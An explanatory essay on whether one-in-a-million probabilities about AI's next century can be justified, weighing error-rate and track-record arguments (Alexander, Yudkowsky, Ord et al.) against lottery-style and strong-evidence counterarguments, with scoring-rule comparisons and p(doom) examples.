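# Long-range predictions about AI: how many can be scored, and what error rate they can support

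## What a one-in-a-million claim about AI says

Some people put the chance of a given development in artificial intelligence over the next century at one in a million or lower. In August 2015 that figure came up in a small public dispute over an online calculator for estimating how much AI risk should worry its users. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good), had published the calculator. Users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence (AI that outdoes nearly everyone at nearly every mental task) within a century from a menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%, and people complained that the lowest option was too high. One commenter put the probability of merely human-level AI this century at "very very low, maybe 1 in a million or less". Several others, on Facebook and Tumblr,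 also wanted similarly low options.

The calculator's minimum of 0.01% is one in 10,000, so the commenter wanted a number a hundred times smaller. The commenter also applied that number to human-level AI, which is at least as likely as dangerous superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have human-level abilities and more. Anyone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance must therefore give dangerous superintelligence the same chance or a lower one.

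The blogger Scott Alexander replied at length. He had already been arguing about small numbers the week before, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), where his opponent was the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had written that a $1,000 donation to an AI safety institute might cut the risk of catastrophe by 10^-17, or might cut it by only 10^-66, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander asked what 10^-66 would be like. He imagined a researcher whom a tornado sucks up, a meteorite strikes and terrorists blow up, all in the same second, just as the next US election ends in an exact tie between Trump and Sanders and the man wins the lottery for the second time running. Multiplying his rough guesses for each part gave 10^-65, still ten times likelier than Matthews's smaller number. (One guess aged badly: he gave a Trump–Sanders election one chance in 10,000, and within a year Trump had the Republican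 nomination and Sanders had come second for the Democratic one. With 65 zeroes in play it hardly matters.)

One in a million looks modest next to that, but Alexander replied to the commenter that it is still an enormous claim to make about the next hundred years of technology.

### A bet and an error rate

When a probability expresses a degree of belief, one way to see how strong that belief is is to turn it into a bet. In Alexander's version, a person wins $1 each time they are right about something they hold with 999,999-in-a-million certainty, and loses $1,000,000 each time they are wrong. If their certainty is accurate, they break even on average, because the near-certain gain of $1 offsets the one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000,000. So if the commenter meant the number literally, they should have been roughly indifferent about risking $1,000,000 to win $1 on a bet that there would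 be no human-level AI by 2100.

A one-in-a-million chance also implies an error rate, the share of a set of claims that turn out false. Nobody can rerun the century a million times and count, but a forecaster can make many claims with the same confidence. Someone who gives each of a million different developments a one-in-a-million chance should expect about one of them to happen.

Alexander imagined books filled with claims about scientific and technological progress over the next century, 25 to a page. Examples include that there will be no superintelligent AI, that no simple geoengineering fix for global warming will be found, and that nobody will prove P = NP (a famous open problem in computer science). A book as long as *War and Peace*, about 1,500 pages, would hold 37,500 claims, so a million claims would fill about 27 such books. The commenter's number means expecting about one false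 claim in all 27 books. By the same measure, the calculator's floor means expecting one error every 400 pages, and a forecast of 1% means expecting one every four pages.

Alexander writes that a forecaster who fills the 27 volumes may be wrong at most once. This is slightly too strict, because one error is the average for an error rate of one in a million. If the claims fail independently, a forecaster with that error rate has about a 26% chance of making two or more errors in the 27 volumes. If claims tend to fail together, the average is still one, but most sets of volumes would contain no errors and a few would contain a great many.

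People in other fields treat a one-in-a-million chance as a real quantity. According to Eccleston, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses one chance in a million as its threshold risk when it evaluates standards for toxins, and the risk of being killed by a crashing aircraft is four times that. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, for example in airline safety. The comparison with AI is loose, since human-level AI is not itself a harm. But showing that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance does not show that it can be ignored.

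### Claims, horizons and the company a claim keeps

In forecasting, a claim is a statement about the future that will turn out true or false. Its horizon is the time between the forecast and the date it refers to, and a horizon of ten years or more counts as long-range. In a forecast made in 2015, "this century" gives a horizon of 85 years and "within a century" gives one of 100 years. The horizon matters when a probability is tiny. If the risk is the same every year, a one-in-a-million chance over a hundred years is about one in 100 million for any single year.

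A claim resolves when criteria stated in advance settle whether it is true. "Humans will land on Mars by 2050" should resolve without much argument, but "Human-level AI will exist by 2100" might not, because two people can watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it is human-level. Alexander made a related prediction, giving a 25% chance that superintelligent AI, defined as "better than almost every human at almost every cognitive task", would exist by 2115. That definition is much clearer than most, but people could still disagree about how many humans and how many tasks count as "almost every".

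Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it will rain on about ten of them. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so you can learn very little about a forecaster from one wet day after a 10% forecast, or from one century without human-level AI after a forecast that gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

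A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. Alexander gives the example of an asteroid large enough to kill off the biosphere. He says that, based on the geological record, one arrives about every 100 million years, so the base rate for any given century is one in a million. He thinks that number is right in this case.

Asteroid strikes are all recognisably the same kind of event, but usually somebody has to choose which past events or claims to compare a new claim with. The chosen set is called the reference class, and it can determine the answer. For example, Hillary Clinton's chance, as of 2015, of winning the next presidential election was one in 150 million if the reference class is the roughly 150 million Americans eligible for the office. It was below one in 50 if the reference class is the 50 or so past elections, none of which a woman had won. It was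 about one in two if she is compared with earlier candidates in a similar position in the polls. Alexander made up the first two calculations as examples of how to go wrong, though he admitted that it takes some work to say exactly what is wrong with them.

Choosing a reference class is harder for AI because no past event is much like the one in question. Freitas Groff (2023) looked for reference classes for human extinction or an AI takeover caused by superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-like abilities). He collected sets of events that such a catastrophe would plausibly have seemed representative of beforehand. He offers the resulting probabilities as a starting point for people to adjust and says explicitly that they are not the final word.

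### How much a score can tell apart

Forecasters grade probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the stated probability and the outcome. Two rules are common. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives a version that adds up the squares for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

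Applied to a forecast of 1%, to the calculator's floor and to the commenter's number, the two rules give these scores:

| Stated chance | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01005 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 | −13.82 | −0.000001 |

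The Brier score barely separates the three forecasters. Even if the event happens, the one-in-a-million forecaster does only 0.02 worse than the 1% forecaster on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score in that case drops by 4.6 points for every hundredfold cut in the stated chance. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a forecaster who had said zero would get minus infinity, and recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, which is all the 2015 dispute is about.

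The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. But the two scores treat honest mistakes near zero differently, and the Brier score can give odd results there. Suppose events of some kind happen once in 250 cases. One forecaster always says 1%, which is two and a half times too high. Another always says one in a million, which is 4,000 times too low. On average, the second gets a slightly better Brier score (0.00400 against 0.00402), while the first gets a much better logarithmic score (−0.028 against −0.055). *The problem with the Brier score* gives an even starker example, in which a forecast of zero gets the better Brier score for something that does sometimes happen, and warns that the problem grows as events become more extreme.

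The Brier score may still be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with another field where low probabilities are common. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) favors the logarithmic score for decisions about unlikely events with a large impact. Claims about dangerous AI look much more like the second kind of case.

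The logarithmic score also has a limit. As the table's last column shows, the three forecasters are almost tied as long as the event does not happen. A forecaster who says one in a million where the calculator would have given one in 10,000 gains about 0.0001 points for each claim that holds up and loses an extra 4.6 for each that fails. The bolder number improves the total score only if more than about 46,500 claims hold up for every one that fails, which is a volume and a quarter of Alexander's shelf. A forecaster with a few dozen correct claims has gained almost nothing from the bolder number and has not yet had much chance to be proved wrong.

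### What would have to be true for the number to be right

Arguments about figures like the commenter's often treat three separate questions as one: what error rate the number implies, what record of past claims would support that rate, and whether anything other than a record could support it.

Giving a claim about AI a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong implies that about one in a million claims held with equal confidence will turn out false. This rate doesn't specify which claims count as comparable, and the choice matters a lot. Anyone can fill 27 volumes with correct predictions like "the sun will rise in the east tomorrow", but they are poor evidence of how well a forecaster understands twenty-first-century technology.

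A short record of correct claims is weak evidence for an error rate of one in a million. A forecaster with that error rate would almost certainly get a hundred claims in a row right, but a forecaster who errs once in a thousand would also do so about nine times in ten, so the streak hardly favours the lower rate.

Whether support has to come from a record is a more philosophical question. People say with confidence that a particular lottery ticket will lose because they know how the draw works, not because they have checked a million of their earlier statements about lotteries. Someone can therefore accept the 27 volumes as an account of what the number means and still deny that anyone has to write them. But the lottery shows only that some tiny probabilities have another kind of support, and it is still an open question whether a claim about AI in 2100 has it too.

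Another response is to decline to give a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) concluded that no one can accurately guess the odds of an AI doomsday. Even if that is so, it doesn't help the commenter, because a person who has no idea how likely something is has no grounds for calling it a one-in-a-million chance. People who do give numbers can give much higher ones. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts covered in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026), 18 of 24 AI risks got more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, though the survey asked about harms and not about when human-level AI would arrive.

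People who debate these very small probabilities hold two main positions. Some argue that anyone who says "one in a million" must be prepared to make a million comparable claims and get only about one wrong, and that nobody has good reason to expect such accuracy about the distant future of AI. Others argue that a sound model, or a count of the possible outcomes, can justify such a probability without that track record.

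## The case for demanding a million comparable claims

Defenders of this standard use the million claims to check whether a forecaster really believes their stated chance of error. They don't expect anyone to write the claims out. A forecaster who doubts they could meet the standard should raise their estimate until it matches an error rate they think they could achieve over a set of comparable claims.

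### Equally fraught statements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, gave an early version of the standard in *Infinite Certainty* (2008). He argued that someone who claims 99.99% confidence in a statement is claiming they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once on average. He thought 2 + 2 = 4 might pass this test, because it is extremely simple and everyone takes it for granted, but he didn't think "53 is a prime number" would.

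At 99.9999% the requirement becomes a million "equally fraught" statements with about one error. Yudkowsky worked out that this would take a solid year of talking, at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. (For 99.9999999999%, which takes a trillion statements, he guessed a hundred human lifetimes. At the same pace it would be about 950,000 years, or some 12,000 lifetimes, so he was too generous.)

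The words "equally fraught" matter because they rule out padding. A person could copy 10,000 primes out of a table, but the only risk would be an error in the table. Yudkowsky asked for a new protocol each time so that the speaker could go wrong in many different ways. Likewise, "no human-level AI by 2100", "none by 2099" and "none in Brazil by 2100" are three separate claims, but the same breakthrough could make all three false.

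His example came with a story, which Peter de Blanc (2008) published as a chat log in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*. Late one evening in July 2006, de Blanc asked a friend whether 7 was prime with probability 1. The friend said yes, and agreed to pay $100 if he ever found out it wasn't. De Blanc offered the same deal on 11 and 13, and the friend took both and volunteered 17, 19 and 23. He correctly turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49 and accepted 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47, but then he also accepted 51, which isn't prime because it equals 3 × 17.

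So he lost on the thirteenth number he accepted. He pointed out, fairly, that he had been awake for a day. He understood what a prime number is, but he was tired and had fallen into a rhythm of quick answers. A person who considers only the mathematics will leave that kind of risk out of their probability. The story shows that a false claim can feel exactly like the true ones around it. It doesn't show that people should doubt whether 7 is prime, and it can't be used to measure an error rate, because it involves one tired man whose friend had announced that he was trying to swindle him.

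### Alexander's bet and the routes nobody checked

In his reply to the 2015 commenter, Scott Alexander applies this standard to AI, starting with his bet, which risks $1,000,000 to win $1 on each claim. Someone who is wrong once in a thousand claims would lose about $999 per claim on average. They might not notice for a while, because they have an even chance of winning about $690 or more before their first loss. Alexander doubts that the commenter would want to take the bet on predictions about a century of AI.

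He then considers the type of claim. Predictions that a technology will never be built have a poor reputation, even when leading experts make them. Arthur C. Clarke's maxim was that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The maxim doesn't give an error rate, and people remember the famous failures better than the dull successes. But one-in-a-million confidence is justified only if such claims almost never fail, so even a far lower failure rate than Clarke suggested would undermine it. The commenter also contradicted the field. In the Müller and Bostrom survey that Alexander used, the most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a chance of more than 70% within a century, at least 700,000 times the commenter's figure.

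The last part of his argument doesn't depend on a track record. Even if building AI is too hard for people as they are now, genetic engineering might produce people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and they might solve the problem. If the engineering has a 1% chance of working, and the resulting geniuses have a 1% chance of building human-level AI within the century, this route alone has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the commenter's total for all routes together. Alexander's other example is the theory that evolution had done the hard part of designing intelligence by the time it produced a rat's brain, and that the rest was mostly scaling up. If the theory has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of reaching rat-level AI this century, the combined chance is one in 100.

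Alexander made these percentages up and invites readers to disagree with them. He is asking whether the commenter had thought about either route before naming a number. He overstates the consequence when he writes that "one in a million" commits a person to a less than one-in-a-million chance of greatly enhancing human intelligence. Only the product of the two steps has to be that small, so the commenter could give each step a chance of one in a thousand. That is still a very confident opinion about human genetics, and the commenter needs similar opinions about every other route, because the chances of separate routes add up. If there are twenty routes, their chances can average only one in 20 million.

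Human-level AI could be judged to have arrived without any new invention, depending on the definition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, argues that existing systems were already smarter than an average human when averaged across all common human tasks. Many people would reject that definition, but someone who puts the chance of human-level AI at one in a million has to be almost as sure that no reasonable judge will ever accept one like it.

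### When the argument itself may be wrong

The commenter might answer that they have a good argument, one that considers the routes and arrives at a tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny number from a good argument isn't yet a tiny probability. The three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their subject was physical catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or an accident at a particle accelerator. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they wrote, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

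P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The expert supplies P(X|A), the chance of the event if the argument is sound. People need P(X), the overall chance of the event. Calculating it also requires P(¬A), the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(X|¬A), the chance of the event in that case.

Suppose someone argues that human-level AI has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving if it is. The sound case contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million. The unsound case contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

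The result depends on both guesses. This is what happens to a one-in-a-million argument under different ones:

| Chance the argument is unsound | Event has a 10% chance if unsound | Event has a 1% chance if unsound | Event has a 0.01% chance if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

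The original figure stays roughly the same only if the event was very unlikely even without the argument (the right-hand column) and the argument is quite reliable.

Making the argument's own number smaller doesn't help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at the same Oxford institute of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Put 10^-40 into the example above in place of one in a million and the answer is still one in a thousand. (For the collider it should be far lower, since physicists have other grounds for thinking it safe.)

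Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same point about an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. He distinguishes the model's stated confidence from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He notes that more than once in a billion times, a programmer writes a bug that ruins the results or a staff member publishes the two candidates' chances the wrong way round.

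Alexander argues that a possible mistake in the model should move the estimate towards 50%, even if the mistake could just as well have made the model's figure too low. A person who knew nothing about the race would start near 50%, and only strong evidence could move them far from there. If that evidence turns out to be faulty, they move back. He tests this with the absurd case of an insane person who reports that an angel has announced a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of victory. Nobody would accept that figure by reasoning that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

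An argument that someone trusts to 99% can therefore cut their earlier probability by a factor of about a hundred at most, however extreme the odds it produces. Alexander's favorite violation of this limit is a creationist calculation that put the odds in favor of a divine origin for the living cell at 10^4,478,296 to one. He thinks the arithmetic is probably fine. The calculation covers a cell forming purely by chance, which isn't how biologists think cells arose, and its author didn't allow for the possibility that it didn't apply.

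### How often scientific arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions for evidence on P(¬A). The raw rate in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, was about one paper in 16,000. If every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, the rate estimated from a statistical model would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100. In one count, 62% of retractions were for honest errors rather than misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound, because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it.

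People make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Studies suggest that roughly 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though such errors can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Based on the hospital figures, Ord and colleagues suggest that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who have more time to check their work.

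An argument can also be unsound even when its calculations are correct. "Probing the Improbable" divides soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model that applies it to the case is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Multiplying the chances of all three gives P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, so an argument that scores 99% on each is sound only about 97% of the time. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model, and got 15 megatons where they had predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. A proof that AI can't arrive this century could fail in the same ways, because it would need the right theory of what intelligence takes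 and an adequate model of which machines people will build over several decades.

Their best example, the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator in New York State, involves a number closer to the kind at issue. It relied on an analysis that put the chance of one type of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than two in a billion. The analysis did contain a gap. It used the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such disasters were common. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap and repaired the argument.

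The repaired estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so the experts had missed an important flaw but were still right that the collider was safe. Most of the other evidence also records flaws that may not have made the conclusion wrong. A rounding error in *Nature* rarely reverses the paper's conclusion, and a spreadsheet with a mistake may still have the right total. These rates help to estimate how often arguments contain flaws, but they help much less with P(X|¬A), the chance that the event happens if the argument is flawed. The final answer depends just as much on that chance.

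Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate, and their treatment of the Large Hadron Collider shows how low it may have to be. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the probability of a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument, and they called for more work before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

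### Near-certainty in both directions

The formula works the same way for an argument that something is almost certain to happen, so the standard also applies to pessimists about AI. People in this debate often state a "p(doom)", their guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of the extreme figures in circulation are poorly supported by their original sources.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the former head of AI at Meta, is the usual example of extreme optimism. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives him "a confident 0%" and cites a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, where his entry has the comment "less likely than an asteroid". But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists a 2023 post by LeCun himself in its references, described as "P(doom) < 1%". More recently, Axios quoted him calling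 any figure a wild guess but adding that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong.

These versions require very different records. Someone who says "below 1%" needs fewer than one error in a hundred comparable claims. If the chance of a deadly asteroid in a given century is one in a million, as Alexander estimates, the asteroid comparison requires an error rate at least 10,000 times lower. No record, however long, could support a probability of zero. It would be unfair to attribute the strictest version to LeCun based on somebody else's list, especially when his own post gave a much milder one.

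Yampolskiy is the usual example at the other end. Axios gives his figure as 99.99%, and Fridman introduced him as someone who puts it at "99.99 and many more nines percent". But when Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy answered with an analogy. He said that controlling superintelligence forever would take a perpetual safety machine, which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He added that people would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay that way for a century or more.

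At face value, 99.99% confidence means being wrong about one in 10,000 comparable claims. Suppose that Yampolskiy's argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and that catastrophe has a 50% chance if it is. The total probability of catastrophe then falls from 99.99% to about 99.5%, and humanity's chance of escape rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Allowing for model error makes the estimate less extreme, but catastrophe remains very likely. Similarly, the same allowance raised the chance of human-level AI from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is still unlikely.

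The figure also seems to be conditional. Yampolskiy has said he sees no good long-term outcome if people create general superintelligence, and that the only way to win is not to play. If 99.99% is meant as an unconditional estimate for the next century, it also requires near-certainty that superintelligence will be built in time. When asked about the timing, he said he didn't know for sure.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks LeCun's and Yampolskiy's positions into premises, and each man's premises show where the other's argument could fail. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually through slightly smarter systems, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go. He also expects many groups to build AI, so that good systems can be used against rogue ones. If he is right, a bug need not be fatal, and safety doesn't depend on a single first try. Yampolskiy expects the gap between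 human and machine abilities to grow until defenders can't keep up and a single exploit would be fatal. If he is right, LeCun's guardrails work only for a while. Neither set of premises is obviously silly, yet anyone who is 99.99% sure of either man's conclusion has to be almost as sure that the other's premises don't overturn it.

This argument is much less of a problem for people who give moderate figures. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, gives 10–20% and describes such numbers as gut feeling. He may well be wrong, but a small chance of a flaw in his reasoning hardly changes a figure of 10%, whereas the same chance can double a figure of 0.001%.

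### Does this rule out every small probability?

If every argument might be flawed, it seems that we can't call any probability tiny, even the probability that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that this is no reason to stop dropping pencils. Nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. That is a good reason to go on dropping pencils, but it doesn't establish how small the probability is.

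The formula provides a better reply. The chance that an argument is unsound adds at most P(X|¬A) to the final probability, and for some events that term is tiny. Alexander's example is a lottery with a billion players, including Bob. Even if Alexander has misunderstood how the lottery works, or somebody has fixed it, he has no reason to expect Bob to win rather than another player. He says his is "not a fully general argument" against very high confidence, and he allows for a probability of 10^-20 in cases with many mutually exclusive outcomes.

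More arguments also help, if they are independent. If each has a 1% chance of failing, two will both fail once in 10,000 times, and three will all fail once in a million. If the event would have a 10% chance after all three had failed, the chance of it happening that way is one in 10 million, well within the commenter's limit. Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider had roughly this structure. They argued that any black holes would decay, that black holes which didn't decay would be unlikely to behave in the way a disaster requires, and that even stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Independent arguments are hard to find, though. Three arguments that human-level AI is a long way off could all assume that progress will need a new theory of intelligence, and then one discovery about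 scaling could make all three fail.

The critics can also turn the argument on itself, since it may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues agree and work out the consequences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion and their method puts it at one in a million, the weighted average is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in 10 million. Even a reader who mostly rejects their argument therefore has to put the risk at about a hundred times the report's figure.

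A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action against a disaster so enormous that even a tiny probability seems to justify it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises this objection to its own principle that terrible risks deserve attention at low probabilities, and answers that it isn't relevant to AI at present, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore a 10% risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk is 10%, which is what a person who puts it at one in a million disputes.

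How low an estimate the commenter can justify therefore depends heavily on how likely they would think human-level AI was if they learned that their main reason for dismissing it was mistaken. If they would still think it nearly impossible, they can keep their number, but they need another reason for thinking so, and that reason could be mistaken too. If they would say 5%, and they allow a 1% chance that the main reason is wrong, they can't honestly go below one in 2,000.

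## The case that small probabilities can be justified without such a record

A person with no forecasting record can know that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose. In a draw with 100 million tickets and one winner, every ticket is equally likely to win, so counting the tickets is enough to show that each has a one-in-100-million chance.

Scott Alexander conceded this in the same 2015 reply that mentioned the 27 volumes. He offered to write them by going through a million lottery ticket holders in alphabetical order and predicting that each one would lose. If the draw has 100 million tickets, there is a 99% chance that all million predictions are correct.

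He explained the difference with darts. If a target is half red and half blue, only a superb player could be a million-to-one sure of hitting red, but if blue covers one millionth of the target, even a terrible player can be that sure of hitting red.

A hypothesis can have a small probability before anyone gathers evidence, because it may cover only a small share of the possibilities. Alexander imagines a Christian who says that Jesus either is God or isn't, so the chance must be 50%. An atheist could reply that the possibilities also include Allah, Vishnu, Ahura Mazda and some man nobody has heard of, and that singling out one of them doesn't make it half the total. A more specific hypothesis covers a smaller share. "The winning six-digit number will be even" covers half the possibilities, while "the winning number will be 429,783" covers a millionth of them.

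### Doubt needs reasons too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the early version of the million-claim standard, found that it conflicted with his own judgment about the Large Hadron Collider. He said he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. But he also said that a device with a well-defined one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the collider did. This suggests he thought the collider's risk was below one in a million, which he couldn't claim under his own standard. He acknowledged the inconsistency but didn't resolve it.

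In *Advancing Certainty*, the pseudonymous blogger komponisto (2010) defends the small probability. Anyone who had to make a million statements would get tired and make mistakes, but that tiredness has nothing to do with the evidence for the first statement. komponisto suggests instead imagining a person who programs their whole model of the world into a computer, feeds in the data and reads the verdicts it produces. The number of wrong verdicts then depends on the model and the data, not on the person's stamina.

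The same reply applies to Peter de Blanc's sleepy friend, who accepted 51 as a prime. His carelessness about 51 did not weaken the evidence that 7 is prime. A person who is 99.99% sure of one claim also doesn't have to be able to think of 9,999 others that are just as certain, because they may not know that many things that well.

komponisto also thinks that doubt needs as much justification as confidence. The chance that a model is wrong is itself a probability, and people can't just pick a comfortable one. A confidence level measures "how stupid your model is, if you turn out to be wrong", and the right response to being wrong is to find the fault and fix it. Physicists have found the fault in Lord Kelvin's reasoning, so Kelvin's failure is now weaker evidence against a modern calculation.

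Alexander disagreed. He thought a physicist who has learned from Kelvin should be compared with earlier physicists, possibly including Kelvin, who had learned from their own predecessors. He suggested checking whether the most rational physicists of 1950 had predicted the next 50 years better than those of 1850 had, though he didn't have the answer. If they had, the physicists of 2000 could expect to do better still.

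komponisto had a personal stake in this. They had given a probability of 0.001 in the case of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder, and had backed down within a day when readers called the number overconfident. A year later they said the readers had intimidated them and the number had been reasonable all along. Italy's highest court acquitted Knox in 2015. One acquittal can't show that 0.001 was right rather than 0.1, and 0.001 is in any case a thousand times less extreme than the figure in the AI dispute.

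The computer in komponisto's picture removes fatigue, but it repeats any mistake in the model. Such mistakes can happen without fatigue, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left out a reaction. One of komponisto's readers guessed that even a million fresh copies of himself, each answering a different question, would be badly overconfident in tens of thousands of cases.

Another reader found a much more awkward problem for the million-claim standard. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning $50 million. On average it returns 50 cents. Someone who won't assign any probability below one in a million has to value the ticket at $50, and so should buy as many as possible. A defender of the standard can exclude a million statements about lotteries by requiring independent reasoning for each statement, but this makes the test harder to pass, and not buying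 the ticket even harder to justify. The reader concluded that the test was at fault. There may not be a million very different subjects on which anyone can be so sure, but there are plenty of situations in which people can calculate the odds reliably, and the lottery belongs with those.

That is the best version of the case against the standard, but the 2015 commenter still has to show that a forecast about AI belongs in that group too.

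### What a stranger's name can do

A single piece of evidence can also change a probability greatly. In *strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Before a stranger introduces himself, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Xu guesses that after he introduced himself, the other person would have happily bet at 20 to 1 that the name on his driver's license was Mark Xu.

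Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it's false. Raising the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1 takes a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

The factor is so large because people who lie about their names have many names to choose from. Suppose one person in 20 gives a false name and picks it at random from a million. Someone who isn't called Mark Xu will say "Mark Xu" about once in 20 million times, and someone who is will say it 19 times in 20. That makes the factor 19 million and the final odds 19 to 1. The rarity of the name cancels out, so the final odds depend only on how often people lie.

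Xu adds equally ordinary cases, such as looking up a capital city on Wikipedia or typing an expression into Mathematica. If he is right, a number isn't suspicious just because it is extreme. One reviewer of Xu's post wrote that, after reading the name example, they were no longer nervous about odds beyond 100 to 1. Another took back an earlier comment about how to weigh trillion-to-one evidence on both sides of a question. The two pieces of evidence shouldn't simply cancel out, because such a conflict should almost never arise, and it is far likelier that somebody has misread at least one of them.

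The commenter needs evidence that makes a plausible possibility extremely unlikely, and the name example provides much weaker evidence of that kind. If one stranger in 100 is called John, then hearing a stranger say his name is "Mark Xu" lowers the chance that he is really called John from one in 100 to one in 2,000. His answer multiplies the odds that he is called Mark Xu by 19 million, but it makes John only 20 times less likely because a John might be lying.

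Marcello Herreshoff made a similar point in the discussion of Xu's post. He argued that evidence that shifts the odds by a huge factor often makes an improbable idea worth considering, but much less often makes a plausible idea nearly certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, checking driver's licenses can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, limits his claim to questions with mostly honest sources and tiny starting probabilities. ChatGPT's answer that a complicated, unclear technical claim is "correct" is weak evidence for the claim.

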